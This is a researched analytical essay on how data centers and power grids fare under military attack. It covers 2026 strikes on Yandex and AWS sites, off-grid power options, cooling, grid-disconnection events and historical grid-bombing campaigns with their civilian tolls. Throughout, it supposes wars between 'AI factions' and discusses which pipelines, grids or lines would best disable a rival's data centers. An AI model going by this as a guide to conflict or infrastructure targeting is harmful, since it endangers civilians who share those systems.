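The historian Phillips O'Brien argues that strikes of this kind are effective. He makes the general case in *How the War Was Won* (2015), which argues that the Allies won the Second World War largely by using air and sea power to destroy German and Japanese equipment before it reached the battlefield. Bombing also stopped some weapons from being built and made Germany spend heavily on air defense.

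Parts of this argument fit Russia well. Sanctions would force Yandex to buy replacement chips at high prices through intermediaries. A week before the first strike, Sberbank's chief executive had called the difficulty of buying modern chips the biggest reason Russia lagged in AI. The attacks also forced Russia to consider defending many more buildings, and its digital ministry began talks with the military about protecting data centers. Industry sources expected the shortage and the cost of protection to make computing more expensive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

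The evidence that Russian AI has fallen further behind is much weaker. Sberbank reported no disruption, and its most advanced working supercomputer is in Moscow, far from Balakovo. Yandex says it still has all three of its machines, which were modest by world standards and used a type of chip launched in 2020. Any delay would show up in the models that Yandex releases over the next year or so, and it is too early to see one.

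O'Brien's argument fits the Gulf less well. Iran put an entire AWS region out of action for months, which is more than Ukraine is known to have done to Yandex. Yet Amazon's share price rose about 3 percent after the March attacks. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company has committed to investing $220 billion in 2026, most of it in new infrastructure. Losing the Bahrain region seriously affected customers there but only slightly reduced Amazon's total computing power.

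Direct strikes can probably do lasting harm to an owner that has few sites and cannot replace its chips, but much less to one with data centers all over the world. An AI faction in Amazon's position could absorb many such attacks, so its enemy would have more reason to attack a shared grid or chip supplier instead.

Owners will also adapt. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

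### Losing an app and losing power

These strikes did limited harm to civilians. People in Dubai who could not open Careem could still hail a taxi, and Bank Sepah's customers could still pay by card. Reports of the outages describe failed payments, unavailable apps and lost records, but no deaths.

A power cut is worse than the loss of a data center because it also takes away the alternatives. Card terminals, phone masts and water pumps all stop working. Computing is also much easier than electricity to replace from far away. For example, a bank in Dubai can rent servers in Ireland.

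The gap may narrow as more essential services move to the cloud. SMEX warns that hospitals could lose access to patient records during an outage and make fatal medication errors. According to RUSI, most governments do not know in detail which critical services depend on which cloud sites. The limited harm in 2026 may therefore partly reflect what those buildings happened to host.

For now, a faction that struck a data center would generally endanger people nearby much less than one that cut off the electricity they share with the data center. Drones hit the data center at Balakovo, which draws its power from a nearby nuclear plant, but neither that plant nor a hydroelectric station in the area reported damage. This is probably weak evidence that either side is willing to spare electricity in general, since Russia and Ukraine have both attacked each other's power stations.

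## Can data centers be separated from the public power grid?

If a data center shared nothing with the people around it, an enemy could cut off its electricity without darkening a single home. Most large AI sites still draw on the public grid, but developers have begun to build their own power plants, and a few sites have no grid connection at all. Even those may share a gas pipeline or a waterworks with a city, so it takes three tests to tell how separate a site really is:

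1. Can the site run when the grid is down?
2. Does its fuel arrive by a system that civilians do not use?
3. Can it keep going without shared water, roads, staff and spare parts?

If a site passes only the first test, an enemy gains little by blacking out the region but may attack the pipeline instead. Passing all three tests would protect bystanders best, although a faction that no longer needed public systems would also have less reason to spare them. The table gives rough ratings for five ways of powering a site.

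| Arrangement | Runs without the grid? | Separate fuel? | Needs no shared water, roads, staff or parts? | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, with batteries and diesel | For hours or days | No | No | Most large AI sites |
| Plant beside the site, with a grid connection | Only with the right equipment | Depends on the plant | No | No reliable total |
| On-site gas | Usually, while gas flows | Rarely | For a while | About 2 GW of generators |
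| Solar with storage | Yes, if large enough | Yes | For longer than the others | No large AI site relies on it alone |
| Nuclear | Not with most existing reactors | Yes, for a year or more | No | No AI site runs on it off the grid |

### How much power a large site needs

In September 2026 the largest AI data center was xAI's Colossus 2, near Memphis. The research group Epoch AI estimated its IT power, the electricity its computing hardware can draw, at 946 megawatts (MW). By November a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About four in five of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking could easily be wrong.

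Epoch AI usually assumes that cooling and other equipment raise a site's peak demand by 20 to 40 percent. That would take both sites well above 1,000 MW, or 1 gigawatt (GW).

A data center with a steady demand of 1 GW uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year. An average American home uses a little under 11,000, so the data center needs as much electricity as roughly 800,000 homes. Any private supply has to provide the full 1 GW around the clock.

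### Grid power with batteries and diesel

Data centers usually draw power from the grid and switch to backups when the grid fails. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how the backups take over. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid.) When the grid voltage drops, batteries supply the site instantly. They hold only enough energy to cover a brief disturbance or to last until backup generators, usually diesel, can start. Some sites use a heavy spinning wheel instead of batteries.

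Diesel generators can run a data center without the public grid until the fuel runs out. At 40 percent efficiency, generators supplying 1 GW would burn about 6 million liters a day, or roughly 175 full tanker trucks. After a few days the site would depend on open roads and working refineries. It would also compete for diesel with hospitals and waterworks, which would be running their generators in the same blackout.

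No published count shows how much AI capacity relies on this arrangement, but it clearly accounts for the largest share. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., already serves around 10 GW of large computing sites. It forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). Both figures include cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud services as well as AI.

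### A power plant next door

Some developers put a data center beside a power plant and keep both connected to the grid. The grid supplies the site when the plant breaks down or closes for maintenance, and the plant can sell any power the site does not use.

To keep running through a blackout, a data center must be able to island, or run on its own power while disconnected from the wider grid. The power plant supplying it must match the site's demand from moment to moment without help from other generators. The site also needs switches to separate it and the plant from the grid, and a way to restart the plant without outside power. Without this equipment, even a nearby plant may shut down along with the grid.

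If the plant that powers a data center also serves the public, bystanders are no better off than before. An attacker who destroyed the plant to stop the data center would also deprive homes of its output. And if the plant failed while the data center kept running, the site's whole demand could shift to the grid at once.

American regulators have started to deal with that last problem. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, told PJM to offer new kinds of service to customers who agree to limit how much power they draw from the grid. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a site that mostly powers itself could accept a less guaranteed supply and avoid a long wait for grid upgrades. FERC largely upheld its findings in June 2026, according to National Law Review. These arrangements give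 developers a commercial reason to install equipment for islanding, since a site that can run without the grid for a few hours may get connected years sooner.

### On-site gas turbines

Most private power for AI comes from natural gas. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the data company Cleanview, found 59 American data centers that planned to build about 90 GW of their own generation. Only about 2 GW of that was running by mid-2026, including 1,498 MW at the two Colossus sites, 360 MW at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and 132 MW at a site in Virginia.

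In March, the research firm BloombergNEF also found 2 GW of on-site gas power operating at data centers worldwide, with about 114 GW planned, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Many of the plans may never be carried out. About 60 percent of the capacity in Thomas's survey existed only as announcements or early designs, and Thomas's forecasts for the end of 2027 range from 5 to 13 GW.

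Some of these sites still use the grid or plan to connect to it. Colossus 1 draws 300 MW from the grid, according to Cleanview, while Measured AI's newsletter article *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes the other two Colossus data centers as entirely off-grid. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that the Virginia site has run on its own turbines since September 2025, with a grid connection planned for later. Latitude Media reports that most developers still prefer a grid connection because it is cheaper and more reliable, and that only a handful are trying to operate entirely off the grid.

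Developers generate their own power mainly to get data centers running sooner. A new data center in northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, whereas xAI used mobile generators at Colossus and had its first chips running about four months after work on the site began. Developers in a hurry have little reason to pay for protection against war, and many will connect to the grid once they can.

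Off-grid sites can be very large. SemiAnalysis describes an OpenAI campus in Texas, close to opening, with 1.4 GW of IT power and more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. Together the engines can produce over 2.1 GW, so the campus could probably lose a few dozen and keep running. It should pass the first test comfortably, as long as its gas supply continues.

A gas plant running at 50 percent efficiency burns roughly 160 million cubic feet of gas a day to deliver 1 GW of electricity. It needs 2 GW of heat from its fuel, or about 173 million megajoules a day, and a cubic foot of gas holds about 1.1 megajoules. Many of the small turbines and engines that developers can get quickly are less efficient. At 40 percent efficiency, a plant burns about 200 million cubic feet a day for the same output.

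At ordinary pressure, 160 million cubic feet of gas would fill the Empire State Building more than four times, so a site cannot easily store many days' supply. It depends on a pipeline, usually part of a network that also supplies gas for heating homes. This year New Mexico blocked a planned pipeline, which put in doubt the 2027 opening of an OpenAI and Oracle site that was to have its own 2.45 GW power plant.

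A data center beside a gas field could come closer to passing the second test by running a private pipeline from nearby wells. Thomas notes that developers favor Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania partly because gas is plentiful there. But raw gas usually needs processing before an engine can burn it, and the processing plant may serve a whole region.

### How gas and electricity fail together

Gas-fired plants generate about two-fifths of American electricity. The gas industry needs electricity to run processing plants, equipment at wells and some of the compressors that push gas through pipelines. A shortage of either can therefore cause a shortage of the other.

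A winter storm in Texas in February 2021 killed more than 200 people. Extreme cold froze gas wells and the pipes that collect gas from them, and icy roads kept crews away. Power stations of every type also failed while people were turning up their heating. The most common cause was frozen equipment, followed by fuel shortages, mainly of gas.

The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to disconnect customers to stop the whole grid from collapsing. The cuts peaked at about 20,000 MW. Some of them took power from gas wells and processing plants that the utilities did not know were essential to power stations, and gas output fell further.

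The loop made the failure worse, but the joint inquiry by FERC and NERC found that cold weather reduced gas production more than power losses did. Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News* records that the inquiry led to new cold-weather standards, two of which FERC approved in February 2024. Those standards cover the power system, and FERC has no comparable authority over gas wells.

A data center with its own turbines would have needed gas during that shortage. The state's gas regulator had given priority to homes, hospitals and the power stations that served them, so a private plant for computers would have been among the first to lose its supply. In a war between AI factions, that order of priority might hold only if people still controlled the gas supply.

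On-site gas therefore does less well on the first test than it appears to. It should keep a site running through a local blackout, but a long regional blackout could also cut off its gas supply. A faction that attacked the grid to disable a rival's data center might also shut down another that had never been connected to the grid, along with the heating in nearby homes.

### Solar panels and reactors

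Solar power with batteries does best on the second test because it needs no pipeline, but the installation has to be very large. In a sunny place, panels average about a quarter of their maximum output over day and night. A site that uses 1 GW continuously would therefore need at least 4 GW of panels, covering around 100 square kilometers, and about 16 gigawatt-hours of storage to last through a winter night.

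Bad weather is harder to cover. If heavy cloud cut output to a third of normal for three days, the panels would supply 8 of the 24 gigawatt-hours needed each day. The batteries would have to supply the other 16, or 48 over the three days, which is three times what one night requires. The owner could instead slow the computers down, which is easier during a training run than when users are waiting for answers.

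All the operating plants in Thomas's survey burn gas. Google is developing a campus near Haskell, Texas, with on-site batteries, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026), and Colossus 1 has 168 large Tesla batteries. Batteries only store electricity, though, and those at Colossus are charged by turbines and the grid. An attack on a private solar farm would be preferable for bystanders, because nobody outside the data center would lose power.

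Nuclear plants could also outlast a long interruption in fuel supply, since a typical reactor refuels only every 18 to 24 months. But most existing reactors are designed to work with a grid. They rely on outside power for important safety equipment and normally shut down when they lose it, and they still need electricity to cool the fuel after shutdown. Several companies hope to build small reactors that can run a site alone, but no such reactor yet powers an AI data center off the grid. An attack on a reactor could also release radiation, a danger to neighbors that no other power source in the table carries.

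### Cooling, water and spare parts

A data center has to shut down if it cannot remove its heat. The liquid that cools the chips usually circulates in a closed loop and needs little topping up. The site uses most of its water at the next stage, when it releases the heat to the outside air.

Many data centers remove heat by evaporating water. Each liter absorbs about 2.4 megajoules as it evaporates, and a 1 GW site gives off 1,000 megajoules of heat every second. If evaporation carried away all the heat, the site would use about 417 liters a second, or 36 million liters a day. That would meet the household needs of 120,000 people at 300 liters per person per day. Real sites often use less because some of the heat escapes without evaporation, particularly in cool weather.

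A data center that gets its water from a public utility fails the third test, and this can also make it fail the first, which it would otherwise pass. A regional blackout may stop the utility's pumps, and the data center would then have to shut down for lack of cooling even if it had plenty of its own electricity. If the pumps kept running on backup power, the data center would compete with homes for a reduced water supply.

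Owners can avoid most of this by using dry cooling, which relies on fans and refrigeration, or by drawing on treated wastewater or private wells. Dry cooling uses more electricity, especially on hot days, so an off-grid site needs a larger power plant and burns more gas. Power stations that run on steam also need cooling. A reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so it must release about two gigawatts of heat for every gigawatt it supplies.

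Shortages of staff and parts would take longer to affect an off-grid site. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that such sites need specialist engineers and that turbines and transformers are already scarce. But the investment bank Jefferies, quoted by Latitude Media, estimates that a gas engine can run for 40,000 to 80,000 hours before its first major overhaul, or about 6 to 11 years at 80 percent use, although routine servicing comes much sooner. Losing its suppliers might hardly affect a well-stocked site during a war of a few weeks, but would affect it in a war of several years.

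### When data centers leave the grid all at once

Data centers can also harm the grid, partly because of the equipment that protects them. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The line's protective switches worked properly, but the voltage dipped several times, and data centers in the area switched to their backup supplies. This removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid, and NERC's review found that the utility had disconnected none of it.

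Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a big power station, but they had not planned for losing that much demand. Frequency and voltage both rose, but the frequency peaked at only 60.047 cycles a second, compared with the normal 60, and operators lowered the voltage without a blackout. Most of the lost demand did not return for hours.

A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. That morning a mechanical failure took another Virginia line out of service, and data centers using 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which led others to disconnect. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reports that total demand on PJM's system fell nearly 4 percent, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

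No public blackout followed any of these events, but they show a growing risk. PJM could spread the shock across the Eastern Interconnection, the network that links most of eastern North America. A smaller grid, or one already damaged by war, would be less able to absorb one.

AI factions could make sudden swings in grid demand more common without attacking anything. A faction might switch all its data centers to private power as a precaution, and several factions might do so in response to the same warning. If they later reconnected at the same time, grid operators would have to find gigawatts of supply at short notice. NERC's review already recommends that utilities agree with large customers on how quickly they may reconnect.

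A data center that has never been connected to the grid cannot disrupt it by suddenly disconnecting. The most disruptive sites are those that normally use the grid but can disconnect instantly, and most large data centers work this way today.

### Rules for staying connected

Regulators have responded mainly with ride-through rules, which require large customers to stay connected during brief disturbances in voltage or frequency. Customers may still switch to backup power in an outage.

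Texas has moved fastest. The state's utility commission approved ride-through requirements for large computing sites on July 9, 2026, and they took effect on August 1, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). Some older sites are exempt, but ERCOT (2026) says it may ask them to cut their power use at times to protect the grid. The rules carry no immediate penalty. According to Utility Dive, an operator whose site drops off the grid has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause and another 90 to write a plan for fixing it.

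PJM asked FERC on November 16 to approve its own requirements for computing sites of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to comply from January 16, 2027, and existing ones would get at least a year to do so. PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if data centers had been following them.

National rules are further behind. In May, NERC issued its highest level of alert, with seven actions that grid companies must take. It did so because demand was disappearing within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). In July, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until December 31 to submit its first mandatory standards for computing sites.

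The draft reliability standards covered sites of at least 50 MW with high-voltage connections (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But a PJM manager said in August that this first set of standards would not include minimum ride-through requirements, which NERC was expected to add in 2027.

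Other rules determine which customers lose power first. A Texas law passed in June 2025 lets ERCOT disconnect customers larger than 75 MW when the grid is under stress. If such a rule had applied to a one-gigawatt data center in 2021, operators could have turned it off before turning off hundreds of thousands of homes. But disconnecting a data center that had already left the grid would free no electricity.

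Sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, though the state may still require them to register, according to Utility Dive. The exemption makes sense electrically, since such a site has no grid demand to cut. But it doesn't address gas supply, and a site could meet all of these electrical rules while drawing on the same pipeline as a city during a freeze.

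## Campaigns against power grids in war

Most AI data centers still use the public grid, so an AI faction could stop many of them by attacking a region's grid, as air forces have attacked the grids of whole countries. The United States and its allies attacked the power supplies of North Korea in 1952, Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999, and Russia has been attacking Ukraine's since 2022. These campaigns are still the best record of how repeated attacks on a grid affect people, although none of them was meant to stop computers.

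| Campaign | Attacker's main aim | Damage and duration | Effect on the war | Civilian toll of the outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, June 1952 | Better armistice terms | About 90% of generation, in a few days | Little | Unknown |
| Iraq, January–February 1991 | Weaken air defenses, command and the government | About 88% of generation, in six weeks | Probably small | Possibly tens of thousands, but disputed |
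| Serbia, May–June 1999 | Withdrawal from Kosovo | Brief blackouts, then lasting damage | Disputed | Unknown |
| Ukraine, since October 2022 | Economic damage and civilian hardship | About 9 GW of generation in 2024 alone | Ukraine is still fighting | Millions without heat or power, deaths uncounted |

### North Korea's hydroelectric plants

By the spring of 1952, talks to end the Korean War had stalled over prisoners of war. American commanders hoped to win concessions by bombing the hydroelectric plants that supplied nearly all of North Korea's electricity and some of northeastern China's. Over a few days in late June, their aircraft knocked out about 90 percent of North Korea's power generation. Most of the country had no power for around two weeks, and northeastern China lost almost a quarter of its supply.

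The talks remained stalled, and the two sides did not sign an armistice until 13 months later, after Stalin had died and the United States had a new president. The raids also caused a dispute with Britain, an ally that Washington had not warned. North Korea's army got most of its weapons from the Soviet Union and China, so a shortage of electricity at home did little to weaken it. Earlier bombing had already flattened most North Korean cities, and nobody can now tell how many people died because of the blackout.

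### Iraq: from lost power to disease

The American-led coalition started bombing Iraq on January 17, 1991, to drive its army out of Kuwait. Planners targeted the power grid to weaken Iraq's air defenses and military command, and some hoped that blackouts would turn Iraqis against Saddam Hussein. By the end of the six-week war, the coalition had put about 88 percent of the country's generating capacity out of use, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Planners had meant to spare the equipment that takes longest to replace, but aircrews often hit it.

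Iraqi cities relied on electric pumps for water and sewage. When the pumps stopped, taps ran dry and treatment plants could not purify the little water that still flowed. Sewage backed up into streets and homes or ran untreated into the rivers, where people without tap water were filling buckets. Diarrhea, typhoid and cholera spread as the weather warmed.

Children were already in poor health. Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food before the United Nations imposed sanctions in August 1990, and malnutrition rose in the five months before the war, according to Dyson's *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* (2006). Sanctions also slowed the repairs. In CESR's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis 1991* (1991), foreign researchers who toured the country that year warned that Iraq needed spare parts for power stations, waterworks and sewage plants as urgently as food and medicine.

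Members of that team also carried out the best-known survey of the deaths, reported in *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio and colleagues, 1992). Interviewers independent of the Iraqi authorities visited 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households across the country. They asked every woman aged 15 to 49 for the dates of birth and death of all her children born since the start of 1985. Of 16,076 children, 768 had died. After adjustment for age, the death rate once the war began was 3.2 times the earlier rate. Ascherio and colleagues estimated that this amounted to about 46,900 extra deaths among children under five between January and August 1991. Their margin of error for the increase in the death rate, 2.8 to 3.7 times, would put the number of extra deaths at very roughly 38,000 to 58,000.

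*A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath* (Daponte, 1993) also covered adults. Daponte, a former US Census Bureau analyst, separated excess deaths from those Iraq would have expected without the war. She divided the excess deaths into soldiers and civilians killed in the war, soldiers and civilians killed in the violence that followed, and people who died from the health effects of ruined infrastructure. She estimated that in 1991 about 3,500 civilians were killed directly, 35,000 people were killed in postwar violence, and 111,000 people died from the health effects, about 30 times the number of civilians killed directly.

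Other researchers accept the broad pattern. Conetta's *The Wages of War* (2003) adopts Daponte's figure for civilians killed directly. Mueller's *The Perfect Enemy* puts Iraqi military deaths at no more than a few thousand, far below most estimates, but agrees that losses after the war greatly exceeded those during it. A later survey, *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths*, asked 4,287 adults about deaths among their siblings. Its national estimates cover only people aged 15 to 60, so they cannot be used to check the number of children who died.

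### Bombing, civil war and sanctions

The number of these deaths caused by the loss of electricity is much harder to estimate. In March 1991, Kurds in the north and Shiites in the south rose against the government, which crushed both revolts. More than a million people fled, many of them into cold mountains without food or shelter.

The regional results suggest that this mattered a great deal. Ascherio and colleagues found that child mortality rose to 5.3 times its earlier level in the north and 3.4 times in the south, but only 1.9 times in the central areas and 1.7 times in Baghdad. The coalition had bombed power supplies throughout the country, including Baghdad's. If mortality had risen everywhere only as much as in Baghdad, there would have been about a third as many extra deaths, or roughly 15,000.

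Baghdad also suffered from sanctions, which would make that figure too high as a measure of the harm done by the blackout, but the capital had more hospitals and engineers than the provinces, which would make it too low. Bombs broke the pumps and sanctions kept out the parts to mend them, so some children died only because both happened, and no calculation can divide those deaths between the two causes. Zaidi (1994), in *War, Sanctions, and Humanitarian Assistance*, likewise treats the war and the sanctions as having damaged the same services.

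Research on the sanctions years that followed proved much less reliable. A 1995 survey of families in Baghdad led to claims that sanctions had killed more than half a million children. Zaidi, who had worked on the survey, sent interviewers back to the families and could not confirm many of the deaths. In 1999, UNICEF, the UN children's agency, conducted a larger survey with the Iraqi government's cooperation. Researchers used it to estimate 380,000 to 480,000 excess child deaths from 1991 to 1998.

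In 2005, a working group for a UN inquiry compared these results with Iraq's 1997 census. It concluded that child mortality had risen by only about 10 percent in the early 1990s and said the government might have tampered with the UNICEF data. Dyson rejected that view in 2006, defended the surveys and put the toll for 1991 to 2003 at 670,000 to 880,000. He later changed his mind. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (2017), which he wrote with Valeria Cetorelli, points out that several surveys taken after Saddam Hussein's fall showed no large, lasting rise in child deaths. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that the government had rigged the 1999 survey.

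The 1991 survey does not share that flaw, because its interviewers did not work for the government. The later surveys do not clearly contradict it, because they usually average deaths over about five years. A threefold jump lasting eight months would raise a five-year average by only about 30 percent, which sampling error and forgotten deaths could partly hide. Child deaths therefore probably did rise sharply in 1991, though the size of the rise is uncertain. The much larger totals for the rest of the decade are not reliable evidence of the effects of losing a power grid.

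### Temporary and lasting damage in Serbia

NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, withdraw his forces from Kosovo. In early May it used weapons designed to disable the grid without destroying it. About 70 percent of Serbia lost power, but engineers restored most of it within roughly a day. NATO repeated the attack a few days later, with a similar result.

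In late May 1999, NATO began destroying Serbia's power equipment with explosives. Repairs took far longer than after earlier attacks, utilities rationed electricity, and many people in Belgrade lost running water because the pumps had no power. NATO's spokesman told Serbs that they could have water and electricity back once Milošević accepted the alliance's terms. Milošević accepted them in early June.

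The whole bombing campaign killed about 500 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch. No comparable figure exists for deaths from the outages. The outages probably killed far fewer people than those in Iraq did, because the worst damage came less than three weeks before the war ended, the weather was warm, and Serbia was not also facing a civil war and a near-total trade embargo. Hospitals can usually run on generators for a day without mains power, but the danger grows if repairs take longer than the fuel lasts.

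### Ukraine's grid since 2022

Russia's first attacks on Ukraine's grid were cyberattacks. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015 and blacked out part of Kyiv a year later. Engineers restored service within hours because most of the equipment had survived. The missile campaign that began in October 2022 has done far more lasting damage.

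From autumn 2022 to spring 2023, Russia struck Ukrainian power stations and high-voltage substations. Losing a substation can black out an area even when there is enough generation elsewhere, but operators may be able to reroute power during repairs.

In 2024, the attacks shifted toward power stations. UN monitors recorded nine coordinated waves between March and August, which destroyed about 9 GW of generating capacity, or half of what Ukraine needs in winter. By June, 73 percent of the country's thermal generating units were out of operation. In midsummer, some cities had no power for 12 hours or more a day.

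From October 2025 to March 2026, Russia carried out at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on heating plants in Ukraine, according to the UN Human Rights Office (2026). Strikes on the network caused sudden outages, and the loss of power stations left too little electricity, so operators scheduled cuts. The UN's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) reports that people at times had electricity for only a couple of hours a day. It was Ukraine's coldest winter since 2010, with temperatures below −20°C.

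Central plants heat most homes in Ukrainian cities through pipes that serve whole districts. In January, Russia hit two such plants in Kyiv several times, and each attack cut off heat to nearly 6,000 apartment buildings. UN human rights monitors (2026) reported that the city eventually gave up on restoring central heating to more than 1,100 buildings before the end of the winter.

Russia resumed its attacks on Ukraine's power grid in autumn 2026, and Ukraine could not rebuild all its lost capacity before winter. Strikes on October 13 significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. The energy ministry has counted more than 1,000 strikes since September, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). The UN counted 497 the previous winter, so strikes appear to have increased steeply, though the ministry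 and the UN may count them differently. *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by December 4 the grid operator had extended round-the-clock outage restrictions to most of the country. Ukraine's energy minister says Russia is also attacking repair crews.

Ukraine has struck back, hitting oil refineries across Russia and a power plant in the Belgorod region, where Russian authorities reported temporary power and heating cuts. Much less is known about how these attacks affected civilians, because Russia has not let UN investigators in.

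### Living through the winter

The fullest evidence on daily life comes from the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which reported in October 2026. It drew on accounts from 255 people in nine regions who had lived through the previous winter, as well as doctors, officials and aid groups. According to the UN's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026), a 53-year-old man in Kyiv tried to stay awake at night because he feared dying of cold in his sleep.

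Older and disabled people were often the worst off. During air raids they stayed in unheated apartments, sometimes without water or working medical devices, because they feared the elevators might stop between floors. Schools closed for long periods, and parents told the Commission that their children fell ill in cold homes. The attacks also made it harder to evacuate safely and caused severe mental distress, according to *Russia 'committed war crimes' making civilians suffer in Ukraine, UN inquiry says* (deHahn, 2026).

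The Commission concluded that Russia had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity, and the International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants over earlier strikes on the grid. Russia calls the Commission's data falsified (ABC News, *Russia committed war crimes in Ukraine by attacking energy grid*, 2026) and has described power infrastructure as a legitimate military target (Cyprus Mail, *Russian attacks on Ukraine power grid probably violate humanitarian law says UN*, 2024).

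The 255 accounts are detailed and consistent with what UN monitors saw on their own visits. But they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each hardship was or how many people died.

### Why Kyiv counted no deaths

In March 2026, Kyiv's city government said it had no record of anyone dying from cold because of the power and heating outages, though it had recorded a few deaths from hypothermia, mainly of homeless people outdoors. Yet the Commission reported that medical authorities had documented frostbite, hypothermia and deaths caused by cold indoors, according to 24 Канал's *Взимку ви замерзнете* (2026), a Ukrainian news article that cites CNN.

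Both reports could be accurate, since the Commission looked at nine regions and the city government only at the capital. But Kyiv's count of zero is not good evidence that nobody died. Doctors normally record the illness that killed someone, and cold often kills by bringing on a heart attack, a stroke or a lung infection. Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv reports zero deaths from winter outages* (2026) describes two people in their eighties whose deaths people online had blamed on cold apartments. The authorities attributed both deaths to chronic heart disease, which may be right but does not rule out that the cold hastened them.

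The connection is even harder to see because people may die after the heating is back on. Michele Heisler, medical director of Physicians for Human Rights, told the newspaper that the risk of death peaks five or six days after severe cold and can last for about 23 days.

Researchers can estimate excess deaths without finding the cause of each death. Suppose a city normally has 3,000 deaths in a winter month but has 3,300 in a month of outages, and doctors attribute none of the deaths to the cold. The direct count is zero and the excess is 300. Researchers would then have to subtract people killed by missiles and allow for flu outbreaks.

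In wartime they would also need to know how many people still lived in the city. If a tenth of the residents had left, the expected number of deaths might have been only 2,700, and the excess would be 600 instead of 300. If those who left were mostly young and healthy, the expected number would have fallen by less. Ukraine has not held a census since 2001 and millions of its people have moved, so even a careful estimate of excess deaths would have a wide margin of error. Nobody appears to have published one for the winter of 2025–26.

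### Did the campaigns work?

Studies of coercive bombing have found little evidence that civilian suffering makes governments surrender. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) compares air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War and argues that punishing civilians almost never produces major concessions, because governments will endure heavy losses for goals they care about and people in danger rarely manage to overthrow their leaders. Pape argues that bombing is more likely to work when it convinces a government that its forces cannot win. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter's statistical study, *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), similarly found that governments were more likely to give in when their militaries were more exposed, but that the exposure of their civilians made no clear difference.

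*Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994), by the American air force officer Thomas Griffith, examines attacks on power grids in Korea, Iraq and other wars. It finds that blackouts did not break morale or do much to hinder armies, which use little electricity and have their own generators. Griffith thought such attacks made sense only for slowing arms production in a long war against a country that makes its own weapons and gets no outside help.

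Korea fits these findings well. Iraq is a weaker test because its army left Kuwait after a crushing defeat on the ground, so the effect of the blackout cannot be isolated. Serbia is the strongest evidence against the findings. Stephen Hosmer's *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (2001), a RAND study, argues that damage to civilian infrastructure and fear of worse bombing helped persuade Milošević to settle. Other scholars put more weight on Russia's refusal to back him and the threat of a ground invasion. All three pressures grew in the same few weeks of 1999, so this case alone cannot refute the findings.

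Five autumns of attacks on Ukraine's power grid have not made the government give in, but Russia may be closer to achieving a less ambitious aim. Oleksandr Danylyuk, a RUSI military analyst quoted by ABC News, thinks Russia wants to build up economic damage and destabilize cities, and that its strikes are overwhelming Ukraine's ability to make repairs. Regardless of what their workers think about the war, factories cannot keep normal hours when the power goes off several times a day.

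### Stopping machines instead of breaking morale

An AI faction could stop a rival's computers by cutting their power, without having to persuade anyone. Much of the case against bombing power grids therefore does not apply, because past campaigns succeeded in turning off the electricity and failed mainly at changing people's minds. Griffith's point about generators is also weaker here, since fuel that can run an army headquarters for weeks would last a one-gigawatt data center only minutes.

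Some of the harm might be avoidable. A faction would gain nothing from attacking plants that only produce heat, or from waiting until winter so the cold would do more harm. If it could isolate a data center by cutting the few lines that served it, most homes in the region might keep their power.

Backup supplies, however, would encourage more destructive attacks. Brief blackouts like the first ones in Serbia would barely affect a data center with batteries and a few days' diesel. To shut it down, an attacker would have to do the kind of damage that NATO did in late May, which takes longer to repair and endangers more people.

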